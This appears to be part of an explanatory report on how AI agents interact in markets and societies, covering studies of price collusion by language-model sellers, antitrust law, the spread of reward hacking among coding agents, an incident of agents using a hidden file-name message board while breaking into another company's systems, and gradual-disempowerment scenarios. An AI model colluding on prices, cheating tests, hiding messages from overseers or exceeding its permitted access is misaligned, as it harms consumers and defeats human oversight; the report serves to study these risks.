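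Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile under the variety typical of real markets. In October, Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reported a less comforting result with models from different companies. Each market had four sellers running on small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model), with reasoning off or at its minimum. Lee tested four markets with a single model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models. Each market had 20 runs of 200 periods.

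The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. A seller earns 0.20 per period when all four charge 2.05, 0.34 if it alone cuts its price to 1.50, and 0.08 under competition. With these profits, the formula gives a threshold of 0.54, compared with 0.75 for four shops selling identical kettles. High prices are easier to sustain here because some customers stay with their preferred product even when another is cheaper.

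In single-model markets, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing models made no significant difference on average. Mixed markets with Gemini tended to be more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini opened with the highest price and others followed. Mixed markets with Claude tended to be less collusive. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

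The two studies reached different results on how much variety helps and whether four identical sellers can keep prices high. The choice of model probably explains part of the disagreement. All of Keppo and colleagues' language-model sellers in the main experiments ran on DeepSeek models, and DeepSeek was the weakest of the three models that colluded in Lee's markets. The studies also test different kinds of variety. A Q-learning program responds to prices very differently from a language model, while Claude and Gemini may respond in much the same way. In a separate experiment that Lee discusses, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs.

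Widespread use of one model remains a concern, and *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of how it can help two sellers collude. Some evidence from real markets also suggests that pricing software does not lead to collusion when only one seller uses it. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two German petrol stations competed, profit margins rose once both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Most of that software was older and simpler than a language model.

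The way a company connects a model to its shop can matter as much as the choice of model, so an inspector needs to look at more than the model and the prompt. Bichler and colleagues compared two set-ups in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. In the first, the agent saw the full price history, including its rival's prices, and chose one price every period. Pairs of these agents kept prices high. In the second, the agent received a summary every 25 periods and produced a set of probabilities from which ordinary software drew prices. Pairs of these agents moved towards the competitive price. The second set-up also costs less to run, so some shops might choose it despite the lower prices. When the researchers paired one agent of each kind, one sometimes held a high price while the other learned to charge slightly less and take most of the sales. Both prices could then stay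 above cost.

### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

In the kettle example, the threat of a price war keeps both shops at £30. Without that threat, either shop could gain by undercutting. High prices alone don't show whether such a threat exists. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for it by copying a running market and its agents. In the copy, they forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, then compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions.

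Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the test lowers one seller's price to 1.63. A rival that also drops to 1.63 has matched the whole cut. Some matching is ordinary competition, because a seller that cares only about its current profit would match 29–44% of the cut. Tran and Yu call the response punishment only if it exceeds that share and the cut is unprofitable for the seller that made it.

Q-learning programs clearly passed the test: they answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the seller that had cut first lost money. Of nine language models that set prices from a prompt without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched them in full, but only two of its eight sessions ended with cartel-like profits. Other models set high prices for less strategic reasons. Some judged a price by the size of the number, so multiplying every amount by ten changed their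 prices in real terms, though it should have made no difference. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars did not start one.

Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, in three ways. Trained against copies of itself, it learned a fixed markup close to the competitive level. Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices near the monopoly level but did not learn to punish price cuts. Against a rival that kept undercutting it, it learned to match cuts, and in four of nine runs it did so well enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable. When each of the last two versions played against a copy of itself, both could earn the same near-monopoly profit, but only the one that matched cuts had a way to defend that profit against undercutting.

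These findings weaken one part of Fish and colleagues' explanation. Fish and colleagues found that when one GPT-4 seller charged 1 less, the other charged about 0.10 less in the next period with the first prompt and 0.02 less with the second. They read this as a sign of reward and punishment, but a seller that merely maximised its current profit would respond more strongly than that in the same kind of market. A correlation in noisy prices isn't directly comparable with the response to a forced cut, so GPT-4 may still have punished price cuts. Their main finding, that prices rose well above the competitive level, does not depend on the explanation.

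High prices do not always mean collusion, and Bichler and colleagues avoid the word altogether because of its legal meaning. Lee's GPT sellers overcharged and gained nothing from it, which looks like an error. Tran and Yu's second trained model habitually kept its price high, and any seller that undercut it would have profited. Customers pay too much in all these cases, but the remedies differ. A better model might correct an error, and a single new competitor might end a habit. Sellers that punish price cuts, however, can fight off a new competitor or draw it into charging the same high price.

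In tests so far, measures imposed from outside the agents have reduced collusion more than instructions in their prompts. In Garra's experiments, a warning in the prompt lowered prices without making them fully competitive. A system that charged sellers for the damages they could expect to pay brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third active seller had the largest effect. In another recent experiment, a prohibition in the prompt did not reliably reduce collusion, but a governance graph (a set of rules and penalties that software enforces from outside the agents) did.

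### When the buyer is an agent too

Shopping agents can compare many shops in seconds, which should make high prices harder to sustain. But they usually depend on a platform that decides which products they see first. The platform and its sellers can both profit from the same weakness in an agent without coordinating.

Suppose a platform takes a 10% commission, and two equally good kettles cost £20 and £30. The platform earns £2 from the first and £3 from the second. If shopping agents tend to choose whatever is listed first, ranking software that maximises commission will learn to put the £30 kettle at the top. Meanwhile, that kettle's seller learns which phrases in a description persuade agents to buy. A persuasive description earns the seller more when the kettle is at the top of the list, and putting the kettle there earns the platform more when the description is persuasive. The buyer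 pays £10 more for an equally good kettle, even though the platform and the seller made no agreement.

In the Magentic Marketplace experiment, which tested older models, assistants usually took the first proposal they received, and hidden instructions swayed some of them. More shops would not necessarily help, because they might compete to persuade the agent instead of lowering their prices. An agent that collected all the offers, removed the sales language and compared total prices with ordinary code would be much harder to exploit, although it would still see only what the platform showed it.

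### The agreement that American law requires

American antitrust law is hard to apply when prices rise without an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts read all three words as requiring some form of agreement or concerted action. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this rule to pricing software on 29 July 2026 in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*

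Hotel guests accused several Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing room rates through Rainmaker, a program from Cendyn. According to their complaint, the hotels sent Cendyn current prices and occupancy figures that were not public. The program processed each hotel's figures along with its competitors' and recommended a rate, which clients charged 90% of the time. A lower court dismissed the case because it held that the guests had not sufficiently alleged an agreement among the hotels. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal and let the case continue, without finding that the hotels had fixed prices.

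After the ruling, sellers still do not break Section 1 merely by behaving alike, because each may have reached the same price independently. Without direct proof of an agreement, the guests need other facts that suggest one, such as a motive to conspire or behaviour that would harm a hotel if it acted alone.

Less than a year earlier, another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar complaint about Las Vegas hotels, as Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) recounts. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the new ruling may lead to Supreme Court review. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) nevertheless sees a consensus emerging among courts that a claim can go forward if competitors gave a software company sensitive, non-public data and the company pooled it to recommend prices. Without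 pooled data, courts tend to dismiss the claim that competitors agreed.

The Justice Department has a similar focus. In September Daniel Glad, a senior official in its antitrust division, told companies to "know what data go in" to their pricing tools, where the results go and whether the tools pool competitors' secrets, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). He also stressed that the hotel case was civil and at an early stage. In a criminal case the government would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

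The conduct of the two GPT-4 sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment would probably be legal under this test. They shared no secret data, exchanged no messages and saw only prices that any shopper could see. The conduct of Anthropic's agents with a private channel would be much harder to defend, because they agreed on minimum prices in writing. Even then, a court would have to decide whether an agreement between two programs counts as one between their owners if neither owner knew of it. The hotel case doesn't settle that question, since it concerns people who chose to use a common program.

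Blame is also hard to assign in Lee's markets, because a rule that penalised whoever led the price up would miss the sellers that profited most. Gemini did most to raise the price but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and took more of the sales. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five.

### Dominance without an agreement in the EU

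European Union competition law has two main prohibitions. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements between firms and "concerted practices", which are forms of coordination that fall short of an agreement. Agents that each watch public prices and respond on their own may do neither. Article 102 prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, and it can apply to several firms that hold such a position together.

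The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, are its first full guidelines on abuse that excludes competitors. They state that firms can hold a dominant position collectively through tacit coordination, without any agreement between them. The Commission says that it and others have rarely enforced Article 102 on this basis, but adds in a footnote that the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance.

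The Commission looks for four conditions. The firms must be able to reach a common understanding of how to coordinate, which may only mean following a market leader. They must be able to see whether the others are keeping to it. There must be a credible deterrent against deviating. Customers and outside competitors must be too weak to disrupt the arrangement. The guidelines note that algorithms from platforms or other third parties may help even dissimilar firms to coordinate, and that AI may make rivals' behaviour easier to observe.

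This approach is closer to the economics than searching for an agreement. The third condition is essentially the threat of a price war in the kettle example. The Commission says it need not prove that anyone has made or carried out such a threat, but it does have to show that a deterrent exists. If Tran and Yu are right that most prompted models don't punish price cuts, many markets with high prices would not meet this condition. Their test could help an investigator identify which markets meet it, provided that sellers could be made to hand over working copies of their agents.

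Collective dominance is not illegal in itself, so the Commission would also have to show an abuse. The September guidelines deal mainly with conduct that shuts out competitors, such as selling below cost to drive them away, whereas high prices alone usually attract competitors. Article 102 also prohibits dominant firms from exploiting customers through excessive prices, and the Commission says its principles on dominance apply there too. But the guidelines don't explain how to tell when a price is excessive. The law therefore offers a possible but not yet reliable route against tacit collusion between agents. According to the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, national authorities and courts can use the guidelines as a reference but are not bound by them.

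### Steady prices and the people who pay them

A market with tacit collusion can be very stable. Prices hardly move, and sellers that punish price cuts return to the old price after each disturbance. Businesses and some customers may value that predictability. Shoppers pay less during a price war, although the market is much less orderly.

Lee's market gives an idea of how much stable prices can cost when sellers collude. If a unit costs £1 to make and there are 100 possible customers, about 98 buy at the competitive price of £1.33 and about 76 at the monopoly price of £2.05. Under the experiment's demand formula, the higher price costs customers about £66 in total and gives sellers an extra £48. The remaining £18 goes to no one, mostly because some people go without a product they would have paid more for than it cost to make.

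To collude, sellers must overcome a social dilemma, because each would gain by undercutting the others. Lasting relationships and chances to retaliate, which helped small groups of agents cooperate in other experiments, also help sellers keep prices high for customers.

The harm is also easy to overlook. Customers who have only seen kettles sold for £30 don't know that competition would have lowered the price to £20, and they have no reason to ask while the price is stable. To detect the overcharge, a regulator would need to know the sellers' costs or find a similar town where prices are lower.

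## How shocks and bad habits spread from agent to agent

Pricing agents can keep prices high because each one reacts to its rivals' last move. Mistakes can spread the same way. Suppose one assistant in the town with forty restaurant tables starts to hold spare bookings. A second assistant sees that Friday is nearly full, concludes that tables go early and holds spares too, which leaves fewer tables for everyone else. This is contagion, in which one agent's action becomes part of the information another agent acts on.

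Crowding can look like contagion from outside, but agents that crowd together have reasoned alike from the start. The difference is whether the other agents would have done the same thing without the first one. The other drivers' assistants would still have taken the back road if one had avoided it, but the second assistant might never have started hoarding tables if the first had not. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gives an example of agreement without contagion, in which language models asked separately for trading signals agreed even though they could not communicate.

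### When a habit spreads and when it dies out

A habit spreads if each agent that adopts it passes it on to more than one other on average. Epidemiologists call this average *R*. It equals the number of agents that see an adopter's behaviour multiplied by the chance that each takes it up.

Suppose six other assistants notice each hoarder's bookings, and each has a one-in-four chance of copying them. Then *R* is 6 × ¼, or 1.5. The first hoarder leads to an average of 1.5 more, and those lead to 2.25 more. After ten steps, an average of about 171 assistants have started to hoard, including the first. If the chance of copying is one in ten, *R* is 0.6, and the outbreak averages 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5 assistants, including the first.

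Even with an *R* of 1.5, the habit dies out about one time in three because, by chance, no other assistants may copy the first few hoarders. A developer who sees a bad habit die out in one trial therefore can't be sure that it will die out in the next. The habit also spreads more slowly once most of the assistants that might copy it have done so.

A habit can stop spreading even if some agents would still copy it. If a share *s* of agents never copies the habit, *R* falls to *R*(1 − *s*), which is below 1 when *s* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*. More than a third of agents would have to be immune if *R* is 1.5, and more than two-thirds if *R* is 3.

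### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated traders triggered one another's trades on a large scale in the flash crash of 2010. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints a summary of the official findings, which staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published that September. According to the summary, investors were already nervous about Greek debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of these futures follows the S&P 500 index of American shares.

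The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of as many contracts by the same company, done partly by hand and with attention to price, had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much for long, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then began to sell. With too few other buyers, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, such a program sells 9,000 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 150,000, it sells 13,500, even though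 no new buyer has arrived.

In *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, the economist Marron (2010) blames the crash on this loop between volume and selling. The loop could have grown by itself only if each contract the program sold had led to more than about 11 trades (1 / 0.09). But falling prices also gave other traders reasons to sell. The E-Mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

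At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to the CFTC, the software checks for chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level. One sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. A pause gives new orders time to arrive. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange in the Senate, said the price rose from 1,056.75 to 1,097 within three minutes of reopening.

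Pauses did not help everywhere. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had their own automatic stops, and after these triggered, some firms returned with worse prices and others withdrew. The five-second pause had stopped buyers and sellers together, but the firms' separate pauses mostly removed buyers while customers' orders to sell kept arriving. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

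The trigger remains disputed. The exchange replied that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest part of the fall. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, who pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, the practice of placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. In either case, the other traders were still reacting to one another. Their programs belonged to many competing firms, and in that respect they resemble a society of assistants more closely than most laboratory agents do. They followed much simpler rules than a language model does, but an assistant told to "sell steadily while the market is busy" could make the same mistake.

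### Language models as traders

A language model can compare an asset's price with an estimate of its worth. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this would steady a simulated market. The simulation ran for 100 rounds with a single asset, whose true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and later fell to 90. The price stayed closer to the true value when language-model traders replaced traders that bought and sold at random. With only language-model traders, the average gap was between about 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

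The researchers then gave every trader eight pieces of commentary a round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. The gap rose to five to seven times its size with random traders alone. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% with neutral commentary. But the false commentary also included an instruction to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured obedience.

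In a separate test, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 market situations. They removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and value, then compared what was left. Pairs of models that scored higher on general benchmarks behaved more alike, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. The evidence for the benchmark trend is limited because the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they were not independent, and some of the models were very small.

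If the correlation is real, adding more traders won't average out their shared errors. In the experiment, the leftover behaviour of a single model had a variance of 0.021. The average of ten such traders would have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent. For a thousand traders, it would still be about 0.010.

Ross and colleagues call this common exposure rather than contagion, because the traders went wrong by reading the same commentary, not by copying one another. Common exposure can still start a contagion, since thousands of agents that make the same mistake at once can move a price that everyone else reacts to. One research team ran all the traders, but separate owners would offer little protection if their agents read the same news.

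Evidence on whether such traders copy one another is mixed. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), experiments by the US Federal Reserve found that language-model agents followed the herd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. Another study found that models copied analysts' ratings when these appeared in their instructions or background material. In a simulation with up to 1,000 agents, optimistic beliefs spread until they produced bubbles. In another simulation, a trading program that controlled posts on a social network learned to mislead a trader that followed public sentiment, and so raised its own profit by about 50%. None of the studies in the survey measured herding among agents in live markets.

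The Federal Reserve's result does not rule out the danger that worries European officials, because agents that ignore one another could still all sell on the same news. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, to support the concern that firms using similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise.

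### Cheating that teammates copy

The clearest experimental evidence of contagion comes from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's plan in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a problem with one faulty test, which any correct program would fail. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

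In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which software labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. For GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9% to 86%, and three raised it to 94%.

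Even in teams that started with an empty record, where agents had no example to copy, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this mainly to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone with the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

The agents apparently took the label as permission to cheat and learned how from their teammate's code. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code cheated as well. Rejecting bad work therefore isn't enough to stop cheating from spreading if other agents can still read that work.

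The habit could also carry over to new work. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for those that had not. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, where the rates were 39% and 32%.

Not every model copied the cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a model's developer is a poor guide to whether it will copy cheats.

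### One cheater among 256 agents

Vaid also tested whether cheating would spread through 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on GPT-5.6-luna. Each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code, and left the other 191 free to choose. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

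When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It grew about 1.4-fold per round, which suggests an *R* above 1. But the planted cheater's six neighbours made up at most 3% of the agents free to choose, so most of the 11% must have cheated for some reason other than its influence. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty, which suggests that seeing honest agents fail is one such reason.

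On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheater. The same kind of network can evidently be above the threshold for one task and below it for another.

If 1.4 were the true *R*, replacing about three in ten of the free agents with ones that never cheat would stop the growth. Vaid did not test mixed networks, so this is only a rough estimate. All the agents worked for one experimenter and had the same instructions. In a code repository that several companies share, an agent may have less reason to treat a stranger's accepted work as permission to cheat, but it can still learn the trick by reading the code.

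A real incident in 2026 had some of the same features. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents used file names as a hidden message board and shared ways of breaking in. One agent cited "peers doing it" to justify continuing. OpenAI cleared the board without knowing it was there, and the agents later set it up again.

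These agents also had a single owner, and OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test. Anderson thinks the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the example may mainly have encouraged an existing tendency. He also cites a study which found that it is currently easy to stop harmful ideas from spreading between agents, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

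### Conventions, liars and majorities

Agents can pass on useful habits in the same way. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents that interacted repeatedly settled on shared conventions without anyone choosing one for them. Such conventions could help assistants with different owners, for example by establishing which one proposes a meeting time first.

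The group could also develop a bias that its members did not show when tested alone. Agents' memories diverged as they dealt with different partners, and these memories influenced what they chose next. The result held when the researchers changed the prompts and the names of the conventions. The agents in the experiment had no users with competing interests. Among real assistants, a convention might favour some users over others, and a developer that tested each assistant separately could miss this.

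False information spreads only if the agents that receive it believe it. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 by having one agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so its lies would eventually contradict the other scouts' reports, but nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better.

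Anthropic's groups of four showed the opposite weakness, often overlooking decisive facts that only one member had. Making agents more suspicious in general would make them less likely to repeat the liar's claims, but more likely to dismiss a member who disagrees with the majority and is right. Agents need to judge each source separately, for instance by its record. Anthropic ran both experiments on its own Claude models. Agents with different owners would meet more sources with a reason to lie, and might know less about them.

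### Warnings and delays

Corrections spread by the same routes as mistakes. In one of Vaid's experiments without "accepted" labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, but 18 did when an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat. In another, where the team record showed one cheater among six, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they got no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the large networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds when the honest agents gave warnings and 30% when they stayed silent.

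The effect of a warning depended heavily on when and where it appeared. After the same chat warning, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82% did if the software had already labelled it as accepted in the record. A note that an honest agent left in the record, above its own code, had almost no effect. Vaid recommends running hidden tests and getting honest agents' warnings to the team before the software labels any work as accepted.

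A delay gives people or software time to do this. If a habit with an *R* of 1.5 takes one minute per step, it reaches about 171 agents in ten minutes. If agents see one another's work only once an hour, it takes ten hours to get that far. But *R* is still 1.5, so the delay achieves little unless someone uses the time to remove the bad example or warn the others. During the flash crash, even five seconds gave buyers time to return. Delays also have a drawback, because they slow the spread of warnings and good repairs too.

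## Whether competition among agents limits power or weakens human influence

A firm that makes its agents wait so that people can catch mistakes before they spread may lose customers to rivals whose agents act at once. Across a whole economy, this pressure could affect how much influence people keep over companies and governments. People disagree about whether competition among many agents would protect that influence or erode it.

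### The case for many rivals

The argument for competition resembles the argument for dividing power between branches of government. Suppose one company's assistant handled every purchase, job application and complaint in a country. A fault in it would affect everyone at once, and its owner could quietly favour a political party or a chain of shops. With ten rival assistants, a fault in one would affect only its own users, and the other nine companies would have a motive to expose it. If an insurer's agent rejects a valid claim, the customer's agent can check the policy and find the mistake. Users can also leave a company that serves them badly.

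Some evidence suggests that users have real alternatives. Tech Digest's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% as AI competition intensifies* reports that ChatGPT's share of the world market for AI assistants fell from over 50% in January 2026 to 46.4% at the end of May. Google's Gemini had reached 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%. ChatGPT was still growing, so its smaller share doesn't mean many people had abandoned it.

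These protections work only if users notice when an agent has served them badly, which participants in Anthropic's Project Deal did not, and if the agent that checks another's work doesn't make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that agents built on one model may fail together and that their shared error may look like independent agreement. Competition also does little to stop all the companies from moving in the same direction, and some researchers think it would push them that way.

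### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how this might happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many companies or countries, rather than one, have powerful AI.

In Critch's main story, software companies sell assistants that help managers run a business. The assistants become good enough to direct staff themselves, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities then trade more and more with one another. Within a few years most of them have replaced all their workers, and together they can operate without any outside company. Critch calls them the production web.

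The production web sells people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that it harms consumers. By the time people realise that its aims conflict with their survival, they depend on it too much to stop it. It eventually uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but those companies go to countries with looser rules, whose economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose influence. Each version ends the same way because competition rewards further automation, whoever carries it out. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler rejoins them. Similarly, correcting one AI system or closing one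 company might change little, so Critch wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make individual agents safer.

The story does not fully explain why the companies stop serving their owners. Shareholders want profits they can spend, and an agent that served them well would warn them that the farmland was running out. Perhaps each board tells its agent to consult the board less often because consultation slows the company down. Each board might wish the others would stop, but a board that stopped alone would put its company at a disadvantage. The agents would be following instructions while making more and more decisions that their boards would have rejected.

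The strength of this pressure depends on how much human supervision slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and supervision reduces one's growth rate from 10% a year to 9.5%. By the time the unsupervised company has grown a hundredfold, the supervised one has grown about 80-fold and still has about 45% of their combined size. If supervision instead halves the growth rate, the supervised company has grown only about elevenfold and has about 10%. A small slowdown would leave supervised companies influential for a long time, and a government could remove their disadvantage by requiring all companies to have human supervision. A large slowdown would make Critch's story much more plausible.

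### From companies to culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to culture and government. It defines disempowerment as the loss of any meaningful ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and argues that this could happen without any AI system seeking power.

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
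2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them because the systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others, as when rich companies lobby for weaker laws.
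6. If all the systems drift away from what people want, people become disempowered, perhaps to the point where they cannot feed themselves.

Some of people's influence comes from being needed. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that no longer needs its citizens' work to one that lives on oil revenue, which has less reason to listen to its citizens.

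Attempts to fix one system can put more strain on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the government's payments, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this solves the economic problem only as long as the government continues to serve its citizens.

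The early stages of a loss of human influence might be hard to recognise. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that human workers will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, people could lose influence while still holding the jobs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process inside public institutions. Once software makes decisions quickly, human deliberation seems too slow, so institutions cut it back and people get less practice at judging and challenging decisions.

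### The weakest step and the replies

The sixth step is the weakest because it requires the loss of influence to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. The first five steps give reasons to expect people's influence to shrink, but they don't show that people would miss every later chance to restore it.

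The third step also has exceptions. Most pensioners no longer work, yet governments pay attention to them because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one despite its large oil income. These examples suggest that people can keep influence without being economically necessary, at least where strong institutions came first. But both examples come from societies that still depend on human work, so they don't show what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

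*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical reply, includes a guess that such outcomes are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not do what people intend. It also challenges the assumption that handing over decisions is bad, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might give them more effective control over a difficult situation. Finally, it suggests that people might deal with problems as they emerge.

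The podcast host Rob Wiblin raises a more direct economic objection. If people own all the AI systems, they also receive the profits, so people as a whole need not lose income. That doesn't help people who own no shares. Kulveit and colleagues also cite an argument that owners can lose power when an economy grows rapidly, as English landowners did to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution.

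Another criticism is that several accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep improving without interruption, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. Progress over the past year makes a long pause look less likely, but a war, a shortage of chips or a political backlash could still give institutions time to adapt.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people can still intervene, but they doubt that corrections would be easy. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profits on lobbying, and a country that holds back alone may fall behind others. These obstacles are a good reason to act early, but they do not show that later action would fail.

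Ending competition would not remove the danger either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents an argument that people could lose influence in the same way to a single agent whose goal was human welfare. Even without pressure from rivals, such an agent could treat people's power to overrule it as a drawback and try to manage that power. Giving all decisions to one central agent, even one that coordinated well in small workplaces, would therefore remove one way for people to lose influence but create another.

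### The few companies behind many agents

The argument for many rivals also assumes many suppliers. In *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, estimates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had over 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026.

The figure comes from the research firm Sensor Tower, and the three shares that Tech Digest reports add up to the same total. If everyone used only one assistant, two users picked at random would have the same company's assistant about 30% of the time. The data cover AI assistants in general, so they are only a rough guide to who supplies the agents that buy and book things. The market is also concentrated by Sensor Tower's measure of time spent in assistant apps, though the top three are different. In early 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounted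 for nearly 90% of that time.

Counting brands can also make the market look more varied than it is. Perplexity, for example, sells its own assistant but uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The authority explains in the full French text, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*, that using another company's model makes it easier to launch an agent but can leave the developer dependent on that company. Reaching users is even harder for a newcomer, which has to persuade people to install something new, while Microsoft can put its assistant into Office, Google can put Gemini into Android, and Meta can put its own into WhatsApp.

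Users often have more than one agent, which makes it harder for any supplier to lock them in. But an agent learns about its user over time, and much of that knowledge is hard to transfer to another agent. Someone whose assistant has a three-year record of their preferences and purchases may stay with it even when a rival is better.

### What could go wrong when agents do the shopping

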